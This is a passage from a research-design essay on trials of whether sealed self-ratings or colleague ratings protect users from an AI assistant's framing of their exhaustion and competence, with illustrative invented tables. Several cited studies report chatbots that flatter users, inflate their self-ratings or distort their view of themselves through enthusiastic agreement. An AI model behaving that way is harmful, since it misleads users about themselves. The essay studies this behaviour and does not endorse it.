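Opening and reading a sealed rating takes about a minute, and the pause alone might help. Ruth may use it to think about the whole month instead of last night's conversation. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) lists delaying an AI's recommendation among the strategies researchers have studied for reducing overreliance on AI, so the pause is a plausible rival explanation for any benefit from the anchor.

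To separate the two, some users under each framing get a dummy anchor, which takes as much time and as many clicks as the real one but contains nothing about exhaustion. Ruth might open a sealed paragraph she wrote in January about her journey to work. The dummy shouldn't include a number from 0 to 10, because of the anchoring effect.

Here is one possible set of results:

| | Framing effect in points |
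|---|---|
| No anchor | 1.2 |
| Dummy anchor | 0.9 |
| Real anchor | 0.4 |

The pause accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8 points of protection, and the content of the anchor accounts for the other 0.5. If the dummy had also reduced the framing effect to 0.4, an app could protect its users equally well by making them wait a minute, without collecting ratings from their friends.

### When the first questionnaire changes the later answers

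Most trials begin with a baseline questionnaire, which makes the results more precise and can supply the sealed rating. But answering a question can change how someone answers it later. After rating her exhaustion in January, Ruth may start to notice it more. She may remember her answer and stick to it, or guess what the study is about.

A few extra questions on a form can change how people answer the others. *The inclusion of 'then-test' questions in post-test questionnaires alters post-test responses* (Nolte, Elsworth and colleagues, 2012) describes a randomised study of people in a health programme. Adding then-test questions, which asked how people had been at the start, changed their answers about how they were now. A trial that uses a then-test to look for response shift should give it only after the main ratings, on a page that doesn't let users go back.

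In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design with four groups to detect the effect of a baseline. Two groups answer the baseline questionnaire and two do not, and one group of each pair receives the treatment. If the treatment appears to work better or worse among people who answered the baseline, the baseline has changed its effect. In a trial of framings, the opposite framing can take the place of no treatment. These invented averages are for users without an anchor:

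| | "Burnout" | "A busy spell" | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a baseline | 6.4 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| No baseline | 6.6 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

Answering the baseline questions reduced the framing effect by 0.3 points, even though these users never saw their answers again. Just writing down an opinion of oneself may therefore offer some protection. Mor Naaman, who studies how AI writing tools influence people's opinions, seems to rely on this. He told Science News (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*) that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he at least knows the seed of the idea is his.

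The core trial would therefore understate the full benefit of sealed ratings. Everyone in it answers the baseline, so users without an anchor have already had part of the safeguard. The measured protection effect would be 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points, which is the benefit of seeing an old rating. The benefit of writing a rating and then seeing it is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 points, compared with someone who never wrote anything down.

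A baseline can instead make people more receptive to talk of burnout, in which case the trial would exaggerate the influence of framing. Researchers can reduce either problem by asking the baseline questions weeks before the first conversation and mixing them with unrelated ones.

### How many people the trial needs

The required number of people depends on two risks. Significance, usually set at 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. Power, usually set at 80%, is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. On a bell curve these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs

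n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The squared part is 7.85 before rounding. For a framing effect of d = 0.3, n is 2 × 7.85 / 0.09 = 174.4, which rounds up to 175 people per group. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group for their experiment with warning labels to detect a d of 0.15, for which the formula gives 698.

The protection effect needs more people because it is the difference between two differences. It involves four averages, each with its own random error, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. If p is the protection effect in standard deviations, each cell needs

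n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / p²

If the framing effect is 0.3, an anchor that removes it entirely reduces it by p = 0.3, and one that halves it reduces it by p = 0.15. Halving p quadruples the number of people needed to detect the reduction.

| | p | Per cell | All four cells | All four cells, using a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor removes a framing effect of 0.3 | 0.30 | 349 | 1,396 | 712 |
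| Anchor halves a framing effect of 0.3 | 0.15 | 1,396 | 5,584 | 2,848 |
| Invented trial (framing effect falls from 0.6 to 0.2) | 0.40 | 197 | 788 | 404 |

Showing that an anchor halves a framing effect of 0.3 takes about 16 times as many people as showing that the effect exists. These counts include only people who finish, so the trial has to recruit more.

A baseline is worth its risks because it reduces the number of people researchers need, as the last column shows. Much of the variation in March ratings like Ruth's comes from stable differences between people, which their January ratings already capture. If the January and March ratings have a correlation of r, adjusting for the baseline removes a share r² of the variance and reduces the required number of people by the same share. With r = 0.7, researchers need 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 times as many people, or about half.

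A correlation of 0.7 is realistic over a few months. Topp and colleagues interviewed patients twice, three to six months apart, and reported how widely the changes in their mental health scores were spread. If scores varied as much between patients at both interviews, that spread implies correlations of about 0.7 for patients with multiple sclerosis and 0.8 for those with psoriasis. For a more changeable rating with r = 0.5, the saving is only a quarter.

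Published sample-size calculations can be confusing because "effect size" has several meanings. Gao and colleagues calculated that 31 people in each of four groups would be enough for an effect size of 0.3, far fewer than the 175 above. Their number is consistent with Cohen's f, a measure for comparing several groups at once. With two equal groups, an f of 0.3 is equivalent to a d of 0.6.

A trial with too few users can also make the anchor look effective without good evidence that it is. Suppose researchers have 175 users per cell and find a framing effect of 0.30 without the anchor and 0.18 with it, each with a 95% margin of error of 0.21. Only the first effect is statistically significant, which could be mistaken for evidence that the anchor works. The protection effect, which is the only test of the anchor, is 0.12 with a margin of 0.30, so the anchor could have removed the whole framing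 effect, left it unchanged or increased it.

The additional arms need different numbers of users. In the group with a neutral assistant, 175 users with the anchor and 175 without are enough to detect whether the anchor shifts ratings by 0.3 standard deviations. With paid leave that lowers exhaustion by half a standard deviation, 126 users per cell are enough to detect an anchor that completely stops people from reporting the improvement. The dummy anchor needs the most users. In the example above, it falls short of the real anchor by 0.5 points, or 0.25 standard deviations, and detecting that difference takes 503 users per cell before any reduction from using a baseline. Researchers should probably leave the dummy for a second trial and run it only if the anchor works in the first, since the dummy is only useful for finding out why the anchor works.

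### The nearest existing tests

Six searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 turned up no trial that crosses framing of the self with an external anchor. Most covered only papers from 2025 and 2026. The topics were:

- reference points that protect self-assessment;
- remedies for sycophancy that users can apply themselves;
- writing down one's own judgement before consulting an AI;
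- AI feedback and self-concept;
- sycophancy combined with warnings;
- AI suggestions and how people describe themselves.

The searches did not cover news or PubMed, the main index of medical research, so they could have missed a trial in a medical journal.

Experiments on political and social opinions have come closest to the required design. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, some had an AI assistant that suggested arguments in favour, and some had one that suggested arguments against. The suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. The experiment had opposite framings and a group without an assistant, but no safeguard.

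*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose AI suggested arguments for testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

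The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers told some participants before writing, and others immediately afterwards, that the suggestions were biased. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion. A warning contains no information about the user, so it is not an anchor. Participants' earlier opinions could have served as anchors, but the researchers used them to measure the shift. The experiment also did not study self-assessment, and the suggestions on each topic leaned only one way.

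Warnings also made little difference in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which measured a self-assessment. But all the participants talked to an approving chatbot, so the experiment couldn't measure the framing effect with or without a warning. Cheng and colleagues compared approving and disapproving chatbots but tested no safeguard. Combining the two experiments wouldn't show whether a warning changes the framing effect, because they had different participants and neither warned people who talked to a disapproving chatbot.

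Warnings sometimes reduce an AI's influence. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people making medical decisions followed fewer incorrect suggestions when the researchers emphasised the AI's risk of error rather than its accuracy. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. But *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that people were no harder to persuade when they knew an AI had written a message.

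Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may be harder to discount than false information because it concerns the user's view of herself. They also suspect that a general warning fails because people don't think it applies to them. If so, an anchor might do better, since it tells Ruth something specific about herself. But specific information about the conversation may not be enough. In *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 people spent two weeks with a browser tool that flagged flattery and other problems in their own chats. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but this did not necessarily change their behaviour.

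The experiment by Gao and colleagues included something closer to an anchor. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts with an AI's help. Some first saw a chart of values attributed to the AI, and others saw the same chart with their own answers beside it. Seeing the AI's values reduced the share of text people took from the AI by an average of 20%. Their texts also became more distinctive, but only when the chart left out their own answers. This is weak evidence against anchors, because most groups had fewer than 40 usable participants and the experiment measured how people wrote rather than how they judged themselves.

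In a study of insomnia by Tang and Harvey (2006), everyone had a genuine anchor. For two nights, 48 people with insomnia wore a movement sensor and kept a sleep diary. The researchers then told half of them how the two records differed and had the other half discover it through a behavioural experiment, an exercise in which patients test a belief against evidence. Both groups estimated their sleep more accurately over the next two nights, but the behavioural experiment also led to larger improvements in insomnia symptoms and anxiety about sleep (effect sizes from 0.79 to 1.25, compared with −0.06 to 0.31 for being told). Users may therefore need to work through an anchor rather than just read it. Because everyone received the sensor's information, some of the gain in accuracy might have come from monitoring their sleep. The study also can't show whether a sleep record resists framing, since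 nobody was trying to influence how these patients saw their nights.

The closest design used people as the anchor. Swann describes the experiment, which he and Predmore published in 1985, with couples who had been together for 18 months on average. One person in each couple took a sham personality test and received results that contradicted their self-view. That person then spent five minutes with either their partner or a stranger, and rated themselves again. Partners who agreed with the person's self-view protected it from the false results, partners who disagreed protected it less, and strangers did not protect it.

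Everyone in that experiment received results that contradicted their self-view. Whether the results were flattering therefore wasn't random, and the experiment has only part of the crossed design. It also shows a danger, because partners protected people with low self-esteem from praise just as effectively as they protected people with high self-esteem from criticism. If Ruth wrongly thinks she is bad at her job and her deputy agrees, the deputy's rating could keep her from changing her mind when an assistant correctly points out the clean books.

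## Running the test over months

Ruth talks to her assistant most evenings of the year, but the experiments described so far mostly lasted between a few minutes and a few days. To learn about her case, researchers have to keep the framings and the anchor going for months. The longest relevant randomised trials of chatbots ran for four or five weeks, and none included an anchor.

### What one session cannot show

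Influence can build up. Suppose that each month of "burnout" rather than "a busy spell" pushes exhaustion ratings another 0.3 points apart, and that three quarters of any existing gap lasts until the next month. Then

framing effect this month = 0.75 × last month's effect + this month's push

If the push stays the same, the effect climbs towards 0.3 / (1 − 0.75) = 1.2 points, the figure in the invented trial.

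But the framing effect may change over the months. People respond less to things they encounter repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation, so by May Ruth may hardly notice the word "burnout". An assistant with a memory could instead strengthen the effect, because it reads its own earlier descriptions of her and may rely on them more each month. The table shows the effect in points for three invented cases.

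| | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The push stays the same | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| The push halves every month | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| The push grows by 10% every month | 0.30 | 0.78 | 1.37 | 2.66 |

A one-month trial would give the same result in all three cases. By the end of the year, users in one case would hardly need an anchor, while in another the anchor would have to counteract almost nine times as much influence as at the start.

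Anchors can also become outdated or fall out of use. A rating that Ruth sealed in January described her well then, but by September she may have a new manager, two more staff and a bad back, and she may have stopped reading the rating.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that repetition matters. The researchers adjusted an AI model's internal calculations to make five versions, with replies ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people found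 the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging than they had at first.

Other effects appeared only with repeated conversations. After four weeks, users of the warm versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than users of the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues ran a parallel trial in which another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same question a month later. The difference in that trial was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The belief that AI systems are conscious followed the same pattern, with a difference of 4.9 points after a month of conversations and 0.9 points after a single conversation.

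So a one-session trial would have overestimated how engaging people find a warm chatbot and missed its effect on what they believe and want. None of these outcomes is a self-assessment like Ruth's, and nobody knows which pattern her ratings would follow.

### The longest trials so far

The trial closest to Ruth's situation is the three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Its 1,364 American participants either used no AI or discussed personal problems four times a week with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. To make the neutral version, the researchers had a model write each reply without instructions about which side to take, then had it remove any remaining validation.

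By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They reported spending as much time with other people as before, and the researchers concluded that their perceptions had changed, not their behaviour. That may be right, but the trial had no outside record of those relationships. The sycophantic chatbot also gave more self-focused advice, so some conversations with friends may have gone worse. Ratings from friends could have helped distinguish a real decline in a friendship from a harsher judgement of it.

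The result for self-ratings is more surprising, because single conversations with sycophantic chatbots had led people to rate themselves further above average. After three weeks, the difference from the neutral group was only d = 0.06. The p-value of 0.263 implies a 95% range of about −0.05 to 0.17, so a modest inflation remains possible. People may have got used to the praise, or their friends may have corrected it between sessions. The topics may also have mattered, since the researchers chose situations in which users were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, which gives people little reason to feel superior. And the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, so it could not build up a flattering account of each user.

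In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's memory and analysed data from 992 people who sought relationship advice from it for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of its previous conversations with the user, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user. Neither kind of personalisation changed self-efficacy, people's sense that they can cope with what comes up (d = −0.09 for memory and 0.00 for the profile). However, five days is a short time to change self-efficacy, and the study varied how much information the chatbot had about people, not how it described them.

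In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, people in the memory group were already less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session than people in the group without personalisation (d = −0.35), although the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The groups' standing instructions differed from the start, which the researchers suggest may explain the gap. A trial of framings that varies memory should therefore also compare the groups after the first conversation, when memory can't have had any effect.

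Kirk and colleagues also randomly switched memory on or off. Users noticed, rating how much the chatbot remembered at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without, but neither memory nor the chatbot's warmth made a detectable difference to their emotional or social health. The emotional health measure combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being. The 95% range for the effect of warmth on this measure ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but tiny average effects.

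Discussing personal matters for a month led people to report slightly worse emotional health than discussing British policy debates did (−0.06 standard deviations). Talking about problems every day may have made them feel worse, or it may have made the problems easier to recall when they filled in the questionnaire. The trial measured health only by self-report, so its results fit either explanation.

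Unexpectedly, attachment was highest for a moderately warm version of the chatbot and lower for the warmest, perhaps because people found it too much. Similarly, the heaviest talk of burnout may not produce the largest framing effect. Ruth might well push back against an assistant that mentioned burnout in every reply.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports another four-week trial, which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran with 981 people. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse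 outcomes, but because the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, this doesn't show that the chatbot caused those outcomes.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games without AI for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. However, 78 people finished in one group and 77 in the other, so the margin of error is about 0.31 standard deviations, and the trial could have missed an effect larger than the one on social satisfaction in the sycophancy experiment. The researchers also measured self-esteem and social competence, which are much closer to Ruth's second question, but they don't compare the groups on either in the paper.

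Their results give another reason not to rely on users' own accounts of influence. The more humanlike people found Replika, the more they said it had helped their relationships (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day). But how humanlike they found it was not significantly related to their scores on the social health questionnaire.

| Trial | People and length | Self-assessments | Records other than questionnaires | Anchor tested |
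|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 1,364 for three weeks | Self-ratings against other people, humility, social satisfaction | Transcripts, to check the chatbot | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for four weeks | Depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness | Whether users chose to say goodbye to the chatbot | No |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 for four weeks | Loneliness, dependence on the chatbot | Messages and time spent | No |
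| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 for three weeks | Self-esteem, social competence, loneliness | Screenshots to confirm use | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 for five days | Self-efficacy | Personal disclosures in the conversations | No |

The records in the fourth column show how people behaved towards a chatbot. They cannot serve as a comparison measure because they cannot show whether a person's view of herself was right.

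Longer studies are rare. Guingrich and Graziano's summary of earlier research that followed chatbot users over time described only four projects, including the one by OpenAI and MIT. The longest lasted 12 weeks and had 28 participants, all of whom had already chosen to use Replika. Another followed 118 people for three weeks, and in a five-week trial, researchers randomly assigned 149 people either to talk to a chatbot every day or to use AI as they normally would. The summary was not a systematic count, and several of the trials above appeared later. Still, a six-month trial of anchors would have few precedents for keeping people talking to an assigned chatbot for that long.

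### One framing throughout or a new one every evening

The simplest design for a months-long test is to assign each user one framing at the start and keep it until the end. A difference between the groups after six months is then the effect of having one framing rather than the other for that whole time, including anything that built up, wore off or passed through the assistant's memory. This is the comparison that matters for Ruth, because her assistant's framing stays the same from week to week.

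Fixed assignment needs many users, because each user supplies data on only one framing. Researchers who study phone apps often prefer a micro-randomised trial, which repeatedly randomises what each person receives. An exercise app might decide at random, five times a day, whether to suggest a walk, then count the user's steps over the next half hour. One person can supply hundreds of comparisons this way, and the researchers can see whether the suggestions work less well after a month.

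Applied to framing, the coin toss would come before each evening's conversation, and Ruth would rate her exhaustion afterwards. Suppose one evening of "burnout" instead of "a busy spell" raises her rating by 0.05 points, and 95% of any effect lasts until the next evening. If she heard the same framing every evening, the effect would eventually approach

0.05 / (1 − 0.95) = 1 point

A micro-randomised trial compares evenings framed as "burnout" with evenings framed as "a busy spell". Earlier framings were also random, so both kinds of evening follow the same mixture of them, and the lasting effects of those earlier framings cancel out. The comparison therefore gives an effect of 0.05 points, which is correct for one evening but only a twentieth of the effect Ruth would experience over a year.

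Researchers could try to estimate the larger figure by also measuring how the framings from one and two days earlier affect today's rating. But they would have to estimate very small effects precisely and then assume that they simply add up. With a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.05 points is d = 0.025, and detecting it would take about 25,000 ratings for each framing by the formula in the previous section. Comparing people with themselves would reduce that number, but rating their exhaustion every evening might change how they think about it.

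An assistant with memory creates a worse problem, which psychologists call carry-over. On Monday it talks about burnout and saves a note about it. On Tuesday the coin toss selects "a busy spell", but the assistant reads Monday's note before it replies. The two framings become more alike, so the trial measures a weaker contrast than the researchers designed. In the invented transcript check, the "burnout" version returned to a setback in 61% of replies and the "busy spell" version in 22%. After a month of shared notes, the figures might be 50% and 35%.

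Wiping the assistant's memory every night would solve this, but then the trial would no longer test the kind of assistant that many people use. Keeping separate notes for each framing would be better, although the assistant would seem to forget half of what Ruth had told it. With either method, Ruth would still remember the earlier conversations. If the assistant sounded worried about her on Monday and breezy on Tuesday, she would find that odd and might guess what the study was about.

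Repeated coin tosses suit the anchor better than the framing, though carry-over limits them here too. Once Ruth has seen her sealed rating in April, she may remember it in May even if her form doesn't show it. One way to avoid this is to randomise when the anchor starts. Each user keeps one framing for six months and is randomly assigned to see the anchor on her form from the first month, from the fourth month or never. In the sixth month, researchers can compare users who have had the anchor all along with users who got it after three months of influence. If the anchor protects the early starters much better than the late ones, it can prevent a change in self-assessment but has trouble reversing one.

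Whatever the design, researchers should collect the main rating on a day when Ruth hasn't used the assistant, though they can ask some questions right after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions of the chatbot improved people's mood right after a conversation but didn't improve their emotional health over the month. If Ruth fills in her form just after talking to the assistant, her rating will partly reflect that conversation.

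### Cohorts and conversation logs

An observational cohort follows people who decide for themselves which assistant to use and how often. It can last for years and include people who would never join an experiment, and researchers don't have to assign anyone a potentially harmful framing. Its weakness is that people's choices reflect how they are already doing. For example, someone may talk to an assistant at three in the morning because she already sleeps badly.

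The same doubt applies to the link between heavy use and worse outcomes in the trial by OpenAI and MIT, since lonely people may use chatbots more. In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. An average over all users could easily hide what happens to this group, and a trial that recruits ordinary users will include only a few of them.

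Cohort studies are especially weak evidence about anchors. People who keep a diary or ask friends for honest opinions probably differ from people who don't, and they might resist an assistant's framing even without an anchor.

Researchers sometimes try to get closer to cause and effect with a cross-lagged model, which uses the order of events. For Ruth's first question it would consist of two equations:

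exhaustion in March = a × exhaustion in February + b × burnout talk in February

burnout talk in March = c × burnout talk in February + d × exhaustion in February

If b is large and d is near zero, burnout talk predicts later exhaustion, but exhaustion doesn't predict later burnout talk. Comparing b and d is more informative than a simple correlation, and it shows whether the assistant might be following Ruth's state instead of changing her report of it.

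But an earlier remark can predict a later feeling without causing it. In February Ruth starts to worry aloud about the end of the quarter, and the assistant replies with talk of burnout. In March the quarter ends and she is exhausted. In the model this looks like an effect of the talk, though the accounts calendar caused both. Stable differences between people can also distort b, because some users talk about burnout and feel exhausted all year. In 2015 Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman proposed a version of the model that separates such differences from changes within a person, but it cannot remove the influence of causes that change from month to month. Monthly questionnaires will also miss the effect of a remark that affects Ruth for only two days.

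Akbulut and colleagues saw closeness to the chatbot and personal disclosure rise together but couldn't tell which led to the other, so they recommend cross-lagged models for future research. In a trial of anchors, such a model could supplement random assignment but not replace it. Once random assignment had established a framing effect, the model could help explain it, for example by showing whether users adopt the assistant's words before their ratings change.

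Conversation logs provide much larger samples. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's view of reality, replace their value judgements or take over decisions that depend on their values. The potential for severe distortion of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those on software.

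Two of their findings support the idea that an assistant can change people's self-assessments without inventing anything. Where the potential for distortion was at least moderate, the usual mechanism was enthusiastic agreement with what the user already believed, and the assistant rarely fabricated anything. The subject was often the users' ideas about their own identity and abilities. The distortion usually grew during the conversation, as users sought agreement, received it and built on it.

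The logs provide much less evidence of what happens to people afterwards. To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow one user from March to April. They counted a distortion as having taken hold only if the same conversation contained signs of it, such as the user describing how they had acted on a false belief. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations and think this is probably a minimum. A user who came to think less of herself but didn't mention it would not be counted. There was also no comparison group, so we cannot tell what these users would have believed without the assistant.

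User satisfaction can't replace such a sign, because a thumbs-up from Ruth shows only that she liked the reply. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for distortion received more approval than average.

Logs are most useful inside a trial, where researchers have users' permission to link every conversation to the monthly ratings and the comparison measure. Logs from ordinary use can help researchers plan the trial by showing how often assistants apply labels like "burnout" and how strongly they word them. Researchers would learn little about ordinary users from testing a framing that almost never occurs outside the laboratory.

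### When people leave the trial

Trials of a few weeks typically lose between a tenth and a sixth of their participants. Akbulut and colleagues lost just under 10% in five days, Kirk and colleagues 11% in four weeks, and Guingrich and Graziano 15% in three. If 15% of the remaining users left every three weeks, about a quarter would remain after six months. The invented trial needs 404 people to finish, so it would have to recruit more than 1,600.

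The true figure may be better, because people who dislike a study tend to leave early. Of the 28 people who left the Replika trial, 12 did so in the first week, 13 in the second and only 3 in the third. Guingrich and Graziano sent reminders, checked screenshots and paid weekly bonuses, and the people who stayed did their task on 6.6 days a week. A trial could start with an unpaid or low-paid practice fortnight, so that most of the people who are going to leave do so before random assignment, though the results would then apply only to people willing to keep answering questionnaires.

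Dropout is a more serious problem when its rate differs between groups. In the three-week sycophancy experiment, 15.7% of people in the AI groups failed to finish, compared with 10% in the group without AI. To finish, the AI groups had to complete 12 conversations and the other group only two surveys. The extra work probably drove some people away, though the stricter definition of finishing also accounts for some of the difference. More work doesn't always lead to more dropout. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, slightly more people dropped out after a single conversation (13%) than during a month of conversations, perhaps because people easily forget a study after a month without contact.

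An anchor adds work too, and it can be unpleasant. Imagine 100 "burnout" users with an anchor that does nothing, who would average 6.4, the same as users without one. The 15 most exhausted, who average 9, can't face another reminder of how well they felt in January, and they leave. The average of the other 85 is

(100 × 6.4 − 15 × 9) / 85 = 5.9

This is the same average as in the invented trial's table, where it seemed to show that the anchor was protecting people. The error equals the share of people who leave multiplied by the difference between the leavers' average and the stayers' average. Here that is 0.15 × (9 − 5.94), or about 0.46 points.

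Akbulut and colleagues, and Guingrich and Graziano, analysed only the people who finished, which leaves a trial open to this error. Statistical methods for missing data, such as the one in the sycophancy experiment, use people's earlier answers to account for those who left. They work if those answers capture the reasons for leaving. If Ruth was fine in April, became exhausted in May and left before the May form, her earlier answers don't show her exhaustion.

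Researchers should first try to lose fewer answers. People who stop using the assistant can still answer the two questions about exhaustion and competence, which takes a minute, and the researchers should pay them for doing so. The researchers can also make the forms equally long for everyone by giving users without an anchor something neutral to read. Finally, they can recalculate the protection effect, assuming that people who left one group would have given ratings one or two points higher than those who stayed. If this mild assumption makes the effect disappear, the trial provides little evidence of protection.

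### Other assistants and new models

Over six months, few users will talk to only one AI. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 33% of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the year before it began, mostly general assistants such as ChatGPT. If Ruth hears about burnout from the assistant being tested and then asks another one whether she is just busy, she gets some of both framings. This mixing shrinks the framing effect in every group, so there is less influence for an anchor to protect users from.

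Users can also show the anchor to other assistants. Ruth might photograph her sealed rating and ask a chatbot to interpret it, though this is the one record that is supposed to be free of AI. The form can include a question about whether she has done this.

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about other AI use, and their results held up when they adjusted for it. In a long trial, the same adjustment could remove some of the effect that the researchers want to measure. A user who finds talk of burnout upsetting may go to another assistant because of it, so outside use may partly result from the framing. The main analysis should not adjust for outside use, but the researchers can report how much each group had.

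The assistant used in the trial can also change, because companies update their models and a new version may follow the same instructions differently. If all groups get the update on the same day, the comparison between them remains fair, but participants use a different assistant in the last three months than in the first three. A decline in the framing effect could then come from habituation or from a new model that no longer emphasizes setbacks.

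Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for distortion seemed to rise, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. Without random assignment, the researchers couldn't tell whether the new models were responsible, different people had started to send feedback, or people had come to trust AI more.

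A trial can avoid updates by using a single version of the model throughout. The sycophancy experiment ran between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, so no company could alter or withdraw it. The drawback is that the assistant is out of date before the results appear. This seems acceptable for a first test of anchors, since the results would be hard to interpret if the framing changed during the trial. If a change of model becomes unavoidable, the researchers should switch everyone at once and send the new model the same fixed messages they used to check the old one. Starting users in several waves also helps. An update then reaches some of them in their second month and others in their fifth, so researchers can separate its effect from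 that of time.

### When to renew an anchor

An anchor becomes less informative about the person who made it as it ages. In the study by Topp and colleagues, health ratings three to six months apart correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8. If the correlation for Ruth's kind of rating is 0.7 after six months and keeps falling by the same proportion every six months, it would be 0.49 after a year and 0.34 after eighteen months. Based on the squares of these correlations, the sealed rating would explain about half of the variation in later ratings at six months, a quarter at a year and an eighth at eighteen months. The decline is usually slower than this because some differences between people are stable.

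Ruth could seal a new rating every six months, but by then the assistant may have influenced it. In the first row of the table near the start of this section, the framing effect reaches 0.99 points in month six. If users without protection sealed new ratings at that point, the "burnout" group's anchors would be about a point higher than the "busy spell" group's, and each group's anchor would then support the assistant's description. A two-month break from the assistant before the new rating would still leave 0.56 points of the effect, because three quarters of it lasts from one month to the next.

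A sealed self-rating is therefore worth keeping but hard to renew. Other anchors are safer to update. A watch adds a new record every night, and the firm's count of late evenings is always current. A colleague can give a new rating every three months, as long as that colleague works alongside Ruth and doesn't mostly learn about her workload from lunch conversations. The form can then show the old self-rating and the new outside record together, each with its date. Suppose Ruth rated her competence 7 in January and rates it lower now. If the average rating from the same three colleagues has also fallen, from 7 to 5, she has reason to take the decline seriously. If their average is still 7, she has reason to ask why her own rating fell.

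The researchers have to fix the renewal dates before the trial. If users could ask for a new anchor whenever the old one felt wrong, the "burnout" group would probably ask more often, because its members feel further from their January selves. The framing would then affect how old each group's anchors were.

Nobody knows how often an anchor is worth renewing, but a trial could test this by randomising renewal. Half of the users with an anchor could receive new colleague ratings after three months, while the other half keep the old ones. Renewal is worth the extra work if the new ratings give more protection at six months and also let people report real changes more fully. Schünemann and colleagues found that patients' earlier answers made little difference to their reports after about three months, so three months is a sensible first interval to test.

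## Measuring the gap between self-report and anchor

By the end of the trial, the researchers have Ruth's own exhaustion rating, the anchor if her form showed one, and a comparison measure that she has never seen. Psychologists have warned for more than half a century against the most obvious way to compare her rating with that measure, which is to subtract one from the other. Under this method, if she writes 7 and her colleagues' ratings average 5, her divergence is 2, and the researchers would check whether an anchor brings such gaps closer to zero.

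### What goes wrong when researchers subtract

Subtraction requires a common unit, so seven hours of sleep can't be subtracted from a rating of 6. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, discussed scores for change over time but applied their criticism to any difference between two measures. They required that each score on one measure correspond to a definite score on the other. Even two scales from 0 to 10 can fail this requirement. If colleagues rarely give anyone less than 4 or more than 6, one point from them may mean as much as two points from Ruth.

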